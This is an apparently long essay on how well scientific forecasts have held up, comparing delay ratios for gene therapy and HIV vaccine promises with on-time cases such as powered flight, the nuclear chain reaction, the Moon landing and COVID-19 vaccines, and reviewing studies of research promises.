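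### Forecasts around the first trial

French Anderson, who led the first approved trial, had been making forecasts since 1968, when he said in a speech that the first attempts to correct genetic defects would come "within the next few years", according to TIME's *Battler for Gene Therapy*. In 1978 the Nobel prize-winning biologist David Baltimore said that putting a normal gene into a patient's immature bone marrow cells "might be tried within the next five years". *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases* (Porteus, Connelly and Pruett, 2006) quotes the passage as an example of the optimism of the time.

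Anderson's team treated its first patient in September 1990, 22 years after his speech and 12 after Baltimore's article. But both men had forecast only an attempt, and others had made attempts before then. In 1970 an American doctor, Stanfield Rogers, gave a rabbit virus to two German sisters who could not break down the amino acid arginine. He thought the virus carried the enzyme they lacked. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put genes into the bone marrow cells of two patients in Italy and Israel without his university's permission. Neither experiment helped the patients. The two forecasts were therefore literally correct, but an attempt is a poor milestone because a rash researcher can make one before the technology works.

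Others were warier. In *Gene therapy for human genetic disease?*, Friedmann and Roblin (1972) opposed any further attempts for the foreseeable future, arguing that scientists knew too little about how cells control their genes, how a faulty gene produces a disease, and what the side effects would be. By 1984 Anderson was more careful too. In *Prospects for human gene therapy*, he named delivery, gene expression and safety as requirements, wanted more animal studies before anyone treated a patient, and gave no date for his forecast.

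He also acquired a financial stake in 1986, when he and a venture capitalist founded a company to make retrovirus carriers. He was then working at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, and the company had first rights to technology from his laboratory.

The 1990 trial treated two girls with ADA deficiency. The review committee voted 16 to 1 in favor. The dissenter, Richard Mulligan, whose work on retrovirus carriers had made the trial possible, called it "bad science". Around then, Anderson told TIME, "Now we can find out if gene therapy is really going to work." A year later he told a British newspaper that the first girl's improvement was "so clearly from the gene therapy", and that if doctors could inject the carriers, "millions of people can be treated" (Highfield, 1991, *How do you define a human being?*).

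Both girls' white blood cell counts rose, but *Gene therapy on the move* explains that both also stayed on regular doses of the enzyme they lacked. The enzyme hid the effect of the new genes by removing the advantage that corrected cells would otherwise have had over uncorrected ones. Keeping the girls on a treatment that worked was ethically right, but it meant the trial could not show how much the genes had done.

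### The 1995 review

Strickland reported that Harold Varmus, the NIH director, set up an outside panel to review gene therapy partly because of what he called "hyperbolic claims by overly enthusiastic scientists" and the journalists who listened to them. The panel published its findings in December 1995 in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995).

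By June 1995 the NIH had approved 106 gene therapy trials, and 597 people had received new genes. The agency was spending about $200 million a year, and industry was spending more. No trial had definitively shown that the treatment worked, and no researcher had used it to permanently cure a genetic disease, even in an animal. Most of the trials could not have shown a benefit, because they were small and had no proper control groups. Very few of the patients' cells took up the new gene.

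The panel concluded that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their results. It worried about families who believed that a cure was "just around the corner". People with cystic fibrosis, for example, might neglect their lung care, and couples might decide to have a child counting on a treatment that did not exist. The panel declined to predict when patients would benefit. It also found no sign that a shortage of money was holding back clinical work, so the field could not blame slow progress on funding, as fusion researchers do. It mainly advised researchers to return to the laboratory and build better carriers for the genes. It thought the level of funding was about right, so the field avoided the collapse that followed ALPAC's report on machine translation.

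Anderson had sounded a little more cautious that summer. He told a conference that the real revolution was decades away and that the field had "a lot of hype but also a lot of hope", according to BioWorld (1995). He added that more than 600 patients had been through trials without reportable side effects. This was weak evidence of safety, since a treatment that barely gets into the cells has little chance to do harm.

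His boldest forecast with a deadline appeared around 1998 in TIME's *Fixing the Genes*. He said that in 20 years gene therapy "will have revolutionized the practice of medicine" and that virtually every disease would have a gene therapy among its treatments. He conceded in the same article that there was still no conclusive evidence of success against any human disease. Inder Verma of the Salk Institute in California in effect claimed that one breakthrough was missing when he said the only three problems were "delivery, delivery and delivery". Verma was building a new gene carrier out of HIV.

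### Two setbacks

James Wilson, who directed the gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, told TIME that the field had stalled in the early 1990s when patients' immune systems attacked the gene carriers. His institute was testing an adenovirus carrier at the time in adults with OTC deficiency, a liver disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the disease, joined the trial in 1999 and received the highest of its six doses, about 38 trillion virus particles. He had a severe immune reaction within 24 hours and died of organ failure four days after the injection, according to *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*. Another patient survived the same dose.

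Researchers still do not know why the two patients reacted so differently, but *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes an experiment on a sample of Gelsinger's blood frozen before his treatment. When researchers mixed the sample with the carrier and added immune cells, the cells released far more IL-6, an inflammatory signal, than they did with blood from healthy donors. Something already in his blood, possibly antibodies from an old infection, seems to have primed the reaction. If so, no single dose was safe for everyone, and a trial that raises the dose step by step would not reliably detect the danger.

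Government inspectors also found that the researchers had failed to report safety information, enrolled ineligible patients and not properly informed participants, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. The death was therefore partly a failure of conduct, and it put most researchers off using adenoviruses to treat the liver. Many moved to adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that causes no known disease and provokes a weaker immune response. Wilson was right about AAV, which he had already called "kind of a new wave" in the TIME article.

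The second setback came from the field's first clear success. In 1999 a team in Paris led by Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo began treating boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, who are born with almost no working immune system. The team used a retrovirus to put the missing gene into their bone marrow cells, and a London team later did the same. Of the 20 children in the two trials, 18 survived, most with good long-term immunity, according to *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches in Patients With X-Linked Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease*. But six developed leukemia between two and 14 years after treatment, and one of them died.

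The retrovirus had inserted itself next to genes that can cause cancer, mainly LMO2. The viral DNA that switched on the new gene also switched on its neighbor. Researchers had widely discussed this risk beforehand, as *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2 Are Predictive of the Leukemias* notes, but they had never seen a case. Porteus and colleagues calculated why the animal tests had missed it. A mouse in a typical study received about 100,000 treated cells, each with at least one insertion, whereas a 70-kilogram patient on the same dose by weight would receive 350 million. Testing as many insertions as one patient gets would take 3,500 mice, and mice live only about two years, less time than the leukemias took to develop.

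Michael Blaese, who had run the 1990 trial with Anderson, had by then written with Morgan, in *Gene therapy* (1999), that early speculation about a quick revolution in medicine "has clearly been wrong".

### What arrived

China approved the first gene therapy, a cancer treatment called Gendicine, in 2003, according to William Haseltine's *Gene Therapy, DNA's Past, RNA's Future*. American and European regulators never approved it. By 2014 gene therapy had restored sight in about 40 people with an inherited form of blindness (Lewis, 2014, *Gene Therapy's Second Act*). Four products show how gene therapy reached the market in the West.

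| Product | Approved | Disease | Launch price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glybera | Europe, 2012 | a rare disorder in which fat builds up in the blood | about €1 million | one patient outside trials; withdrawn in 2017 |
| Strimvelis | Europe, 2016 | ADA deficiency | €594,000 | very few patients, at one hospital in Milan |
| Luxturna | United States, 2017 | one form of inherited blindness | $850,000 for both eyes | in the trial, 13 of 20 treated patients could follow a course in very dim light; no untreated patient could |
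| Casgevy | Britain and United States, 2023 | sickle cell disease | $2.2 million | in the trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crisis for at least a year |

Strimvelis came 26 years after the 1990 trial and treats the same disease. The idea behind Casgevy is older. As a Harvard undergraduate in the 1950s, Anderson suggested at a seminar that doctors might cure sickle cell anemia by changing genes, and a visiting scientist told him it was a stupid thing to say. Casgevy changes genes, though not in the way he imagined. Doctors remove the patient's blood-forming cells and use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut a stretch of DNA that keeps the fetal form of hemoglobin turned off. The cells then make fetal hemoglobin, which does the work of the faulty adult form. Because no virus inserts a gene at random, the danger that appeared in Paris doesn't arise in the same form. But the patient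 first needs strong chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells. By the fall of 2025, only a few dozen people had received the treatment outside trials.

In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor made for him alone. He had CPS1 deficiency, which causes the same dangerous build-up of ammonia as Gelsinger's disease. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed an editor to correct a single wrong letter in his DNA, and had it ready in about six months. They delivered it in tiny fat particles, which provoke much less lasting immunity than a virus does, so he could have three doses. Afterward he could eat more protein with less medicine. The doctors did not take a liver sample because of the risk, so they do not know how many liver cells they corrected.

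By the end of 2025, American regulators had approved more than a dozen treatments that add or edit a gene, not counting those that turn a patient's immune cells against cancer. The most widely used, Zolgensma, had reached several thousand children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The most expensive, Lenmeldy, cost $4.25 million. Pfizer dropped a hemophilia treatment in early 2025 for lack of demand.

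Both of the old obstacles still cause harm. In 2025 two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an AAV treatment for muscular dystrophy that requires a very large dose, and regulators later restricted it to patients who can still walk. By 2024, seven of the 67 boys treated in trials of Skysona, a gene therapy for a brain disease, had developed blood cancers. Skysona uses a carrier derived from HIV, a type researchers had expected to be safer than the one used in Paris.

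Verma was mostly right that delivery was the problem, and several approved products now use the kind of carrier he was building. But solving delivery meant dealing with the immune reaction, the dose and where the gene inserts into the genome, and each took years.

| Forecast | Milestone | Horizon | Reached | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 1968 | first attempt | "few years", taken as 5 | 1970 | 0.4 |
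| Anderson, 1968 | first approved trial | 5 years | 1990 | 4.4 |
| Baltimore, 1978 | first attempt | 5 years | 1980 | 0.4 |
| Baltimore, 1978 | first approved trial | 5 years | 1990 | 2.4 |
| Anderson, about 1998 | a gene therapy for virtually every disease | 20 years | open | at least 1.4 |
| Collins and Thrasher, 2015 | gene editing in the clinic | 25 years | 2023, first approval | 0.3 |

The last row comes from Collins and Thrasher (2015), a review in *Gene therapy* that predicted what the next 25 years would bring. Its forecast was safe because gene-editing trials had already begun. Anderson's forecast of about 1998, which covered virtually every disease, is still far from being met. As recently as August 2026, *Advances in gene transfer technologies* described gene therapy as the only possible cure "in certain cases".

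### What Heckler said about the vaccine

HIV is a retrovirus, so it permanently inserts its genes into the cells it infects. Gene therapists wanted a carrier that could do this. The cells HIV infects are the ones that coordinate the immune system.

On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She compared the research effort to an arrow that had hit the target "only two or three rings away from the bulls-eye". Her statement, circulated by McGinnis (1984), ends with the vaccine: "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years." The accompanying fact sheet, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), gave a slightly firmer forecast, that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years.

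Within three days, NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that a vaccine "might be developed within two years". Even the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* gets it wrong, saying Heckler hoped that a vaccine could be "produced within two years".

Her actual statement has a delay ratio of 1.7, since her department's first vaccine trial began at the NIH in August 1987. The misquoted version has still not come true, and its ratio is at least 21. She also hoped that a blood test would be widely available within about six months. Regulators licensed one in March 1985, after a little over ten months, so that forecast's ratio is also 1.7.

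Heckler nevertheless encouraged people to expect a working vaccine soon, reasoning that scientists could make one now that they could mass-produce the virus. There were good precedents for this. Scientists learned to grow the polio virus in ordinary cell cultures in 1949 and had a vaccine in 1955. For measles, the same process took from 1954 to 1963. In 1985 James Curran, the head of the government's AIDS program, was already discussing vaccination of the whole American population (Los Angeles Times, *Mass Use of AIDS Vaccine in U.S. Seen*). In May 1997 President Clinton set a goal of an AIDS vaccine within ten years. The ratio of actual to target time for that goal is now at least 2.9.

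### Why the usual method fails

Most vaccines imitate an infection that people recover from. Someone who survives measles is immune for life, so a vaccine only has to produce the same immune response without the disease. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so there is no natural recovery to copy.

The virus also changes very fast because its copying enzyme makes frequent errors. After a few years, one infected person carries many different versions, and antibodies that block one often miss the others. The parts of the virus's outer protein that cannot change much are hard to reach, because sugar molecules that resemble the body's own cover much of the surface. Within days of infection, some copies go dormant inside long-lived immune cells, where antibodies can't reach them. So an HIV vaccine has to stop the infection almost at once, whereas a flu vaccine can be useful even if it only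 makes the illness milder.

Some people with HIV make antibodies that block many strains, usually after several years of infection. Two trials reported in 2021 gave volunteers infusions of one such antibody, VRC01. It did not significantly reduce infections overall, but it cut infections by about 75 percent for the strains most sensitive to it, which made up less than a third of those in circulation. So antibodies can prevent HIV infection, but researchers still need a way to make the body produce the right mixture of them.

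### The vaccine trials

More than 40,000 people have taken part in the eight main trials of whether a vaccine prevents infection.

| Trial | Reported | Volunteers | Estimated protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, mainly North America | 2003 | 5,403 | 6%, consistent with none |
| VAX003, Thailand | 2003 | 2,546 | none |
| Step, Americas and Australia | 2007 | 3,000 | none; more infections among vaccinated men |
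| RV144, Thailand | 2009 | 16,402 | 31% |
| HVTN 505, United States | 2013 | 2,504 | none |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 2020 | 5,404 | none |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2021 | about 2,600 | 25%, consistent with none |
| Mosaico, Americas and Europe | 2023 | about 3,900 | none |

The Step vaccine used a disabled adenovirus, of the same type used in Gelsinger's gene therapy, to carry HIV genes into the body. Among the men in the trial, 49 of the 914 who received the vaccine became infected with HIV, compared with 33 of the 922 who received a placebo. The excess was largest in men who were uncircumcised or already had antibodies to the adenovirus.

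RV144 is the only one of the eight trials with a positive result. In that Thai trial, 51 vaccinated people became infected, 31% fewer than the 74 in the placebo group. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in two other analyses of the same data. South African researchers then tested an improved version, adapted to the local strain, in HVTN 702, and found 138 infections in the vaccine group and 133 in the placebo group. Either the Thai result was luck, or the protection was too weak to hold up where people are exposed to the virus far more often.

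Researchers have since turned to training the immune system in stages, with a series of different injections meant to lead it toward the rare useful antibodies. In a small trial reported in 2022, the first injection produced the intended type of cell in 35 of 36 people. Nobody has yet shown that the full series protects against infection.

### A drug in place of a vaccine

Meanwhile, drugs took over much of the task of preventing HIV. In 2012 American regulators approved Truvada, a daily pill, to prevent infection. It works very well for people who take it every day, but many don't. Gilead's lenacapavir, which disrupts the protein shell around the virus's genes, largely solves that problem. It dissolves slowly from a deposit under the skin, so people need only two injections a year.

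In a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received lenacapavir became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who took Truvada. In a second trial, mostly among men who have sex with men, two of 2,179 people on lenacapavir became infected, compared with nine of 1,086 on Truvada. American regulators approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention in June 2025.

No HIV vaccine has come close to these figures, but the drug meets only part of the need. Protection fades if people miss their injections, whereas a good vaccine might protect them for years. Its US list price is about $28,000 a year. Generic manufacturers have agreed to sell the drug for about $40 a year in 120 mostly poorer countries from 2027, but health services there will still have to reach each person twice a year.

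Gene therapy has lost ground to other treatments in the same way. Cystic fibrosis was one of its first targets, but most patients now take pills that repair the faulty protein, the best known being Trikafta, which arrived in 2019. Orkin and Motulsky had warned in 1995 that enthusiasm for gene therapy could crowd out such work. They gave the example of statins, which came from studying how the body controls cholesterol. They thought that researchers starting in the climate of 1995 might have gone straight to gene therapy and never found these drugs.

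A substitute does not fulfill the forecast that a vaccine was two years away, and it may make a vaccine harder to develop. Researchers have to offer trial volunteers the best available protection, and the better that protection works, the fewer infections occur. They then need more volunteers and more time to show that a new vaccine works.

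## Technologies that came on time or sooner than expected

Fusion power, machine translation, self-driving cars, gene therapy and the HIV vaccine are the usual examples of overdue technology, and people choose them because the promises failed. People still joke about some failed promises, such as fusion. When a technology arrives as promised, it becomes ordinary, and after a few years hardly anyone remembers the forecast. A list of famous claims therefore overstates how often they fail.

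Some arithmetic shows how strong this selection bias can be. Suppose scientists made 100 claims and half came true on time. Suppose people still quote 40 of the 50 failures but only ten of the 50 successes. Anyone who collects the quotations will find 50 claims, of which 80 percent failed. In general,

odds of failure in the collection = true odds of failure × (share of failures people remember ÷ share of successes people remember)

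In this example, failures and successes are equally common, but people remember failures four times as often, so the collection contains four failures for every success. Nobody knows how much more often people really remember failures, so we can't simply correct for it, but we can look for technologies that arrived on time or early.

### Flight

In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright went home from North Carolina discouraged, because their new glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur as later writing that he had predicted then that men would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In 1908 he remembered the prediction as 50 years, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. Orville remembered it as a thousand years, the version Time printed. The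 brothers flew a powered airplane on December 17, 1903, a little over two years after the remark. The delay ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) is about 0.05 for the 50-year version and 0.002 for the thousand-year one.

The obstacle was in the formula the brothers used to design their wings:

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

*S* is the wing area, *V* is the speed of the air, and *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant *k*, called Smeaton's coefficient, converts the rest into a force. The Wrights had taken *C* from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, and had used an eighteenth-century value for *k*. Their glider gave only about a third of the lift they expected. That fall they tested model wings in a small homemade wind tunnel and found that the accepted *k* was about 50 percent too high, and that Lilienthal's tables did not fit wings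 shaped like theirs. In 1902 they added a movable rudder, which stopped the glider from swinging the wrong way in turns.

The new way of steering was arguably a breakthrough, but the lift problem needed only careful measurement. Neither took much money. Wilbur Wright probably knew as much about the subject as anyone alive and had no reason to understate its prospects, yet his forecast was more than 20 times too long.

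### The nuclear chain reaction

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the London Times report and defends the remark. Rutherford was discussing machines that fire protons at nuclei. A proton that hits can release more energy than it carried, but nearly all miss, so the beam uses far more energy than it yields. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he limited his remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him.

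A better tool, the neutron, was already known. James Chadwick had discovered it in 1932, and *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's account of Rutherford's talk, describes it as certain to prove "a very powerful weapon of research". The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release nuclear energy and played the idea down because he feared a new weapon. If so, his famous wrong forecast was not sincere. But the evidence for this motive seems thin, and his remark makes sense without it.

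Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, saw how neutrons might sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those could strike two more nuclei, and the reaction would keep going. Szilard spent five years looking for such an element before giving up, as he recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940*. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, asking to withdraw it because he "couldn't make the process work". That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

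When Szilard sent word that a nuclear chain reaction might now be possible, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" of one, which he put at ten percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi doubted that a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons to sustain the reaction, as Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret*.

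Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium to find out.

1. Radiation from the radium made a block of beryllium give off slow neutrons.
2. The slow neutrons split nuclei in a piece of uranium.
3. A detector looked for fast neutrons, which could only have come from the splitting.

On March 3, 1939, Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn took one afternoon to detect the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. They estimated that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and Enrico Fermi found the same in a separate experiment. The true figure is about 2.5 per split nucleus, and a chain reaction needs just over one of these, on average, to split another nucleus. Fermi had said "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction, but less than four years later, on December 2, 1942, he led the team that started the first reactor, in Chicago.

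Fermi's 10 percent estimate of the chance of a nuclear chain reaction was probably too low, but a single outcome can't prove that, just as it couldn't prove that Cockcroft's 90 percent confidence in ZETA was too high. Weart notes that even after the March 1939 experiments, a chain reaction looked only barely possible.

Weart also lists nine discoveries behind the atomic bomb, seven of which bear on a reactor. One of the seven dates from 1934, and the other six came between December 1938 and the spring of 1940. So nuclear power was about seven breakthroughs away in 1933 and took nine years, while in early December 1938 it was six away and took four. The six came quickly because physicists learned from each one what to look for next, and several laboratories could look. Groups in New York and Paris, for example, independently found that fission releases neutrons and published within weeks of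 each other. An HIV vaccine may well need fewer discoveries than that, but there is still no vaccine after more than 40 years.

After the discoveries, a lack of money slowed progress. Szilard recalls that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on the chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940, while physicists waited for a promised $6,000.

### The Moon landing

In February 1961 George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, the American space agency, sent his superiors a plan for a Moon landing. The plan stated that "no invention or breakthrough" seemed necessary to show that a safe flight was feasible. It estimated that crews could land between 1968 and 1971, at a cost of $7 billion.

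Low had a stake in the goal, having recommended it at a 1959 meeting partly because it "will be easier to sell", according to NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959). When he sent the plan, no American had been in space or been weightless for more than about a minute. The plan named weightlessness and radiation as the two most serious unknowns. It set out which animal tests, satellites and short flights would resolve them before engineers had to finalize the design, and what to do if the results were bad. For example, if weightlessness proved harmful, the spacecraft would need artificial gravity.

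On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on July 20, 1969, so the delay ratio (time taken divided by time predicted) is 0.95 for Kennedy's deadline and 0.8 for Low's plan.

The public promise held partly because it had two years of slack. That spring, *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, a report by a NASA task group, had set out a plan for a first attempt in 1967. Measured against that date, the ratio is 1.2. Low's working group was right that a landing was feasible and roughly right about the date, but wrong about the cost and the method. The program cost about $25 billion, roughly three and a half times Low's estimate. The group had expected to refuel a spacecraft in orbit with six or seven rocket launches, or else to build a rocket much larger than any then in development.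 NASA instead used one large rocket and sent a small separate lander down from lunar orbit.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, said that a COVID-19 vaccine would take a year to 18 months. Many vaccine specialists thought this reckless, since the fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 2020, nine months after Fauci spoke, a ratio of 0.5 against his upper estimate of 18 months. Every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by April 19, 2021, a ratio of 0.75 for general availability.

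Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, asked specialists for their own dates. They had an average of 25 years in the field, and they answered at the end of June 2020, when the first large trials were about to start. Carnegie Mellon University summarized the results:

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
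| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | April 2021, United States |

On average, the latest date the experts gave for a publicly available vaccine was July 2022, and both milestones came before their average "soonest" date. American officials were predicting early 2021, according to CTV News' *COVID-19 vaccine for general public unlikely before fall 2021*. They had an obvious interest in good news, but their forecast was closer than the experts'. President Trump's hope of a vaccine before the election on November 3 was too early by about a month. A speaker's stake in a forecast is a reason for suspicion, but anyone who judged these forecasts by that alone would have been misled.

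The specialists based their forecasts on earlier vaccines, which companies had developed cautiously, one step at a time. Kane and colleagues had warned that history might be a poor guide, given the scale of the effort. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run in sequence. The science was also mostly ready. Researchers had learned from related viruses how to hold the spike protein on the virus's surface in the shape that antibodies need to recognize, and the chemical change that keeps injected RNA from causing too much inflammation dated from 2005. Still, no regulator had ever approved an RNA vaccine, so calling the science mostly ready is partly hindsight.

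Widespread infection also sped up testing. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill, and the Pfizer trial reached its 170 cases in under four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Researchers now have trouble reaching such numbers in HIV vaccine trials. Developers also had a natural immune response to imitate, because most people recover from COVID-19.

### Electric rockets

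In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from 60 years in plasma physics that people used to joke that electric rocket engines, like fusion, were always 30 years away. These engines use electricity to accelerate a charged gas to several times the speed of a chemical rocket's exhaust. Their push is very weak, but a spacecraft needs much less propellant. Turchi wrote that hundreds of spacecraft used them, but the number was already in the thousands, since each of the roughly 3,000 Starlink internet satellites then in orbit carried one.

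Turchi gives no dated forecasts, so there is no ratio to calculate. The physics of ion engines was already known, since NASA ran one in space in 1964. Engineers still lacked spacecraft with enough electrical power and engines that could run for thousands of hours without wearing out. Turchi credits frequent trials, which let engineers improve the technology steadily. He doubts that fusion can follow the same path, because a useful fusion experiment is large and expensive, but he has some hope for companies that make the machines smaller. He works for one of these companies, but his reasoning fits the history of fusion well.

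### Missing discovery or missing scale

The cases suggest that a project meets its target dates when it lacks only money, factories and trials, and that forecasts fail when it still needs a discovery.

| Forecast | Milestone | Horizon, far end | Reached | Delay ratio | Mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | powered flight | 50 years | 1903 | 0.05 | good lift data, a way to steer |
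| Rutherford, 1933 | power from nuclei | no date | first reactor, 1942 | none | discoveries, including fission |
| Low, February 1961 | Moon landing | 10.9 years | 1969 | 0.8 | scale |
| Kennedy, May 1961 | Moon landing | 8.6 years | 1969 | 0.95 | scale |
| Fauci, March 2020 | first authorized vaccine | 1.5 years | December 2020 | 0.5 | trials and factories |
| Vaccine experts, June 2020 | vaccine for the general public | 2.1 years | April 2021 | 0.4 | trials and factories |

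The second half of the explanation holds up fairly well, as long as "fail" covers predictions that were too pessimistic as well as those that were too optimistic. Nobody in 1933 could have predicted when fission would be discovered, and Heckler could not have predicted in 1984 when there would be an HIV vaccine that worked.

Self-driving cars are a problem for the first half of this explanation. The companies had plenty of money and thought they needed no discovery, but they still took about twice as long as forecast. Laser fusion is a harder case, because NIF had generous funding and a design that computer models predicted would ignite, yet it took about three times as long as forecast. Defenders of the explanation could reply that the models left out some important physics, so the science was not really known. But that makes the explanation circular, because any late project can then be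 said to have lacked a discovery. If a week of weightlessness had disabled the Apollo astronauts, Low's statement that the program needed no breakthrough would now be as well known a mistake as Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine".

How quickly a team can run into the most important failures seems to matter more. NASA could test engines until they broke and fly spacecraft without crews. The vaccine makers learned within months whether their vaccines worked. A self-driving car's worst failures turn up once in many thousands of miles or more, and a fusion experiment can take a decade to build. Before a project starts, an outsider can at least check whether its planners have listed the unknowns, said which tests will settle them and by when, and prepared an alternative. Low's group did all of this, whereas Dostert called machine translation "definitely established" after a demonstration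 with 250 words.

Whether a prediction counts as on time also depends on the milestone. Kennedy promised one landing, and the astronauts accepted risks that no taxi passenger would. If he had promised regular travel to the Moon, his claim would be badly overdue, because nobody has landed there since 1972. The 1959 committee's objectives also included later landings on Mars and Venus, which few people quote. The vaccines reached wide use on time, though, so a modest milestone can't be the whole explanation.

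These cases also have selection bias. The Business Jet Traveler list that includes Wilbur's prediction of 50 years also has a 1903 New York Times editorial that put flight one to ten million years away. People who compile such lists pick doubters who turned out to be wrong, because their predictions are funny, and leave out the many who doubted perpetual motion or flying cars and were right. The survey of vaccine experts is the least affected, since the researchers chose the questions and the experts before anyone knew the answers.

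Doubts also differ from promises because a doubter who says "not with what we know now" has not named a date, so there is no predicted wait to compare with the actual one. Rutherford was talking about the methods known at the time, and he was right about them. Bohr and the French physicists who thought in 1939 that an atomic bomb was many years off, if possible at all, were also right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Scientists then found other methods. Expert doubt has failed in the same way elsewhere, including in AI, where a program beat a top Go player about a decade before many specialists expected it.

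Even where a doubter gave a date, averaging it with the promises would mislead. Wilbur's ratio of 0.05 and the 3.4 for Bishop's fusion forecast average to about 1.7, which looks like a mild tendency to run late. But Wilbur's forecast was too long by a factor of more than 20, and Bishop's was too short by a factor of at least 3.4.

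## Studies that followed many promises at once

Lists of famous claims suffer from selection bias. Researchers can avoid much of it by setting a rule for which promises count, such as every article in certain journals during certain years that promised a new treatment, and then following every matching promise until a fixed date. Because the rule doesn't depend on whether a promise later became famous, the sample includes forgotten ones too.

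Rules for collecting forecasts can go wrong too. For example, the rule Takeda and colleagues used for fusion forecasts let in jokes. But a written rule, unlike a list of famous quotations, lets readers see where the bias is likely to be.

### From the laboratory to the patient

The best-known study of this kind is by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals, including Science, Nature and Cell, and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002, about 20 years later.

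| Stage reached by October 2002 | Promises | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one favorable randomized trial | 19 | 19% |
| License for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% |

Most of the promises never reached a randomized trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Of the 27 that did, 19 had at least one favorable result, but far fewer led to a licensed treatment. Promises that had not led to a published study in people within 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to do so.

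Because there were only five successes, the long-run rate for promises of this sort is uncertain and could plausibly be between 2 and 11 percent. Even 11 percent is low for findings that leading journals had published as promising.

When one of an article's authors worked in industry, testing in people came about eight times as fast, though that figure is also uncertain, with a range of 3 to 19. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives a tenfold increase for industry authors and a threefold one for industry support. Companies may speed up testing, or they may join projects that already look usable. In an earlier commentary, *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis suggested that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and seldom pick up other people's. Either way, an industry author was a good sign that an idea would be tested,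 but the eightfold figure doesn't show that the idea was more likely to work.

Ioannidis also thought so few promises may have come true because the basic science was immature, though many people blame the step from laboratory to clinic. Researchers in the 1980s studied one or a few biological pathways at a time, and later work showed that most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If he is right, many of these scientists thought little was missing because they could not yet see the rest of the problem. Fusion researchers were in the same position in the 1950s, before they knew how badly their plasmas would leak.

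### How long the successes took

In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues published a follow-up in Science on how long successful treatments had taken. They took 32 treatments that at least one article with 1,000 or more citations had found effective between 1990 and 2004, and traced each back to the first article or patent that described how to make or isolate it. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. Respectful Insolence, a cancer researcher's blog, quotes the results at length.

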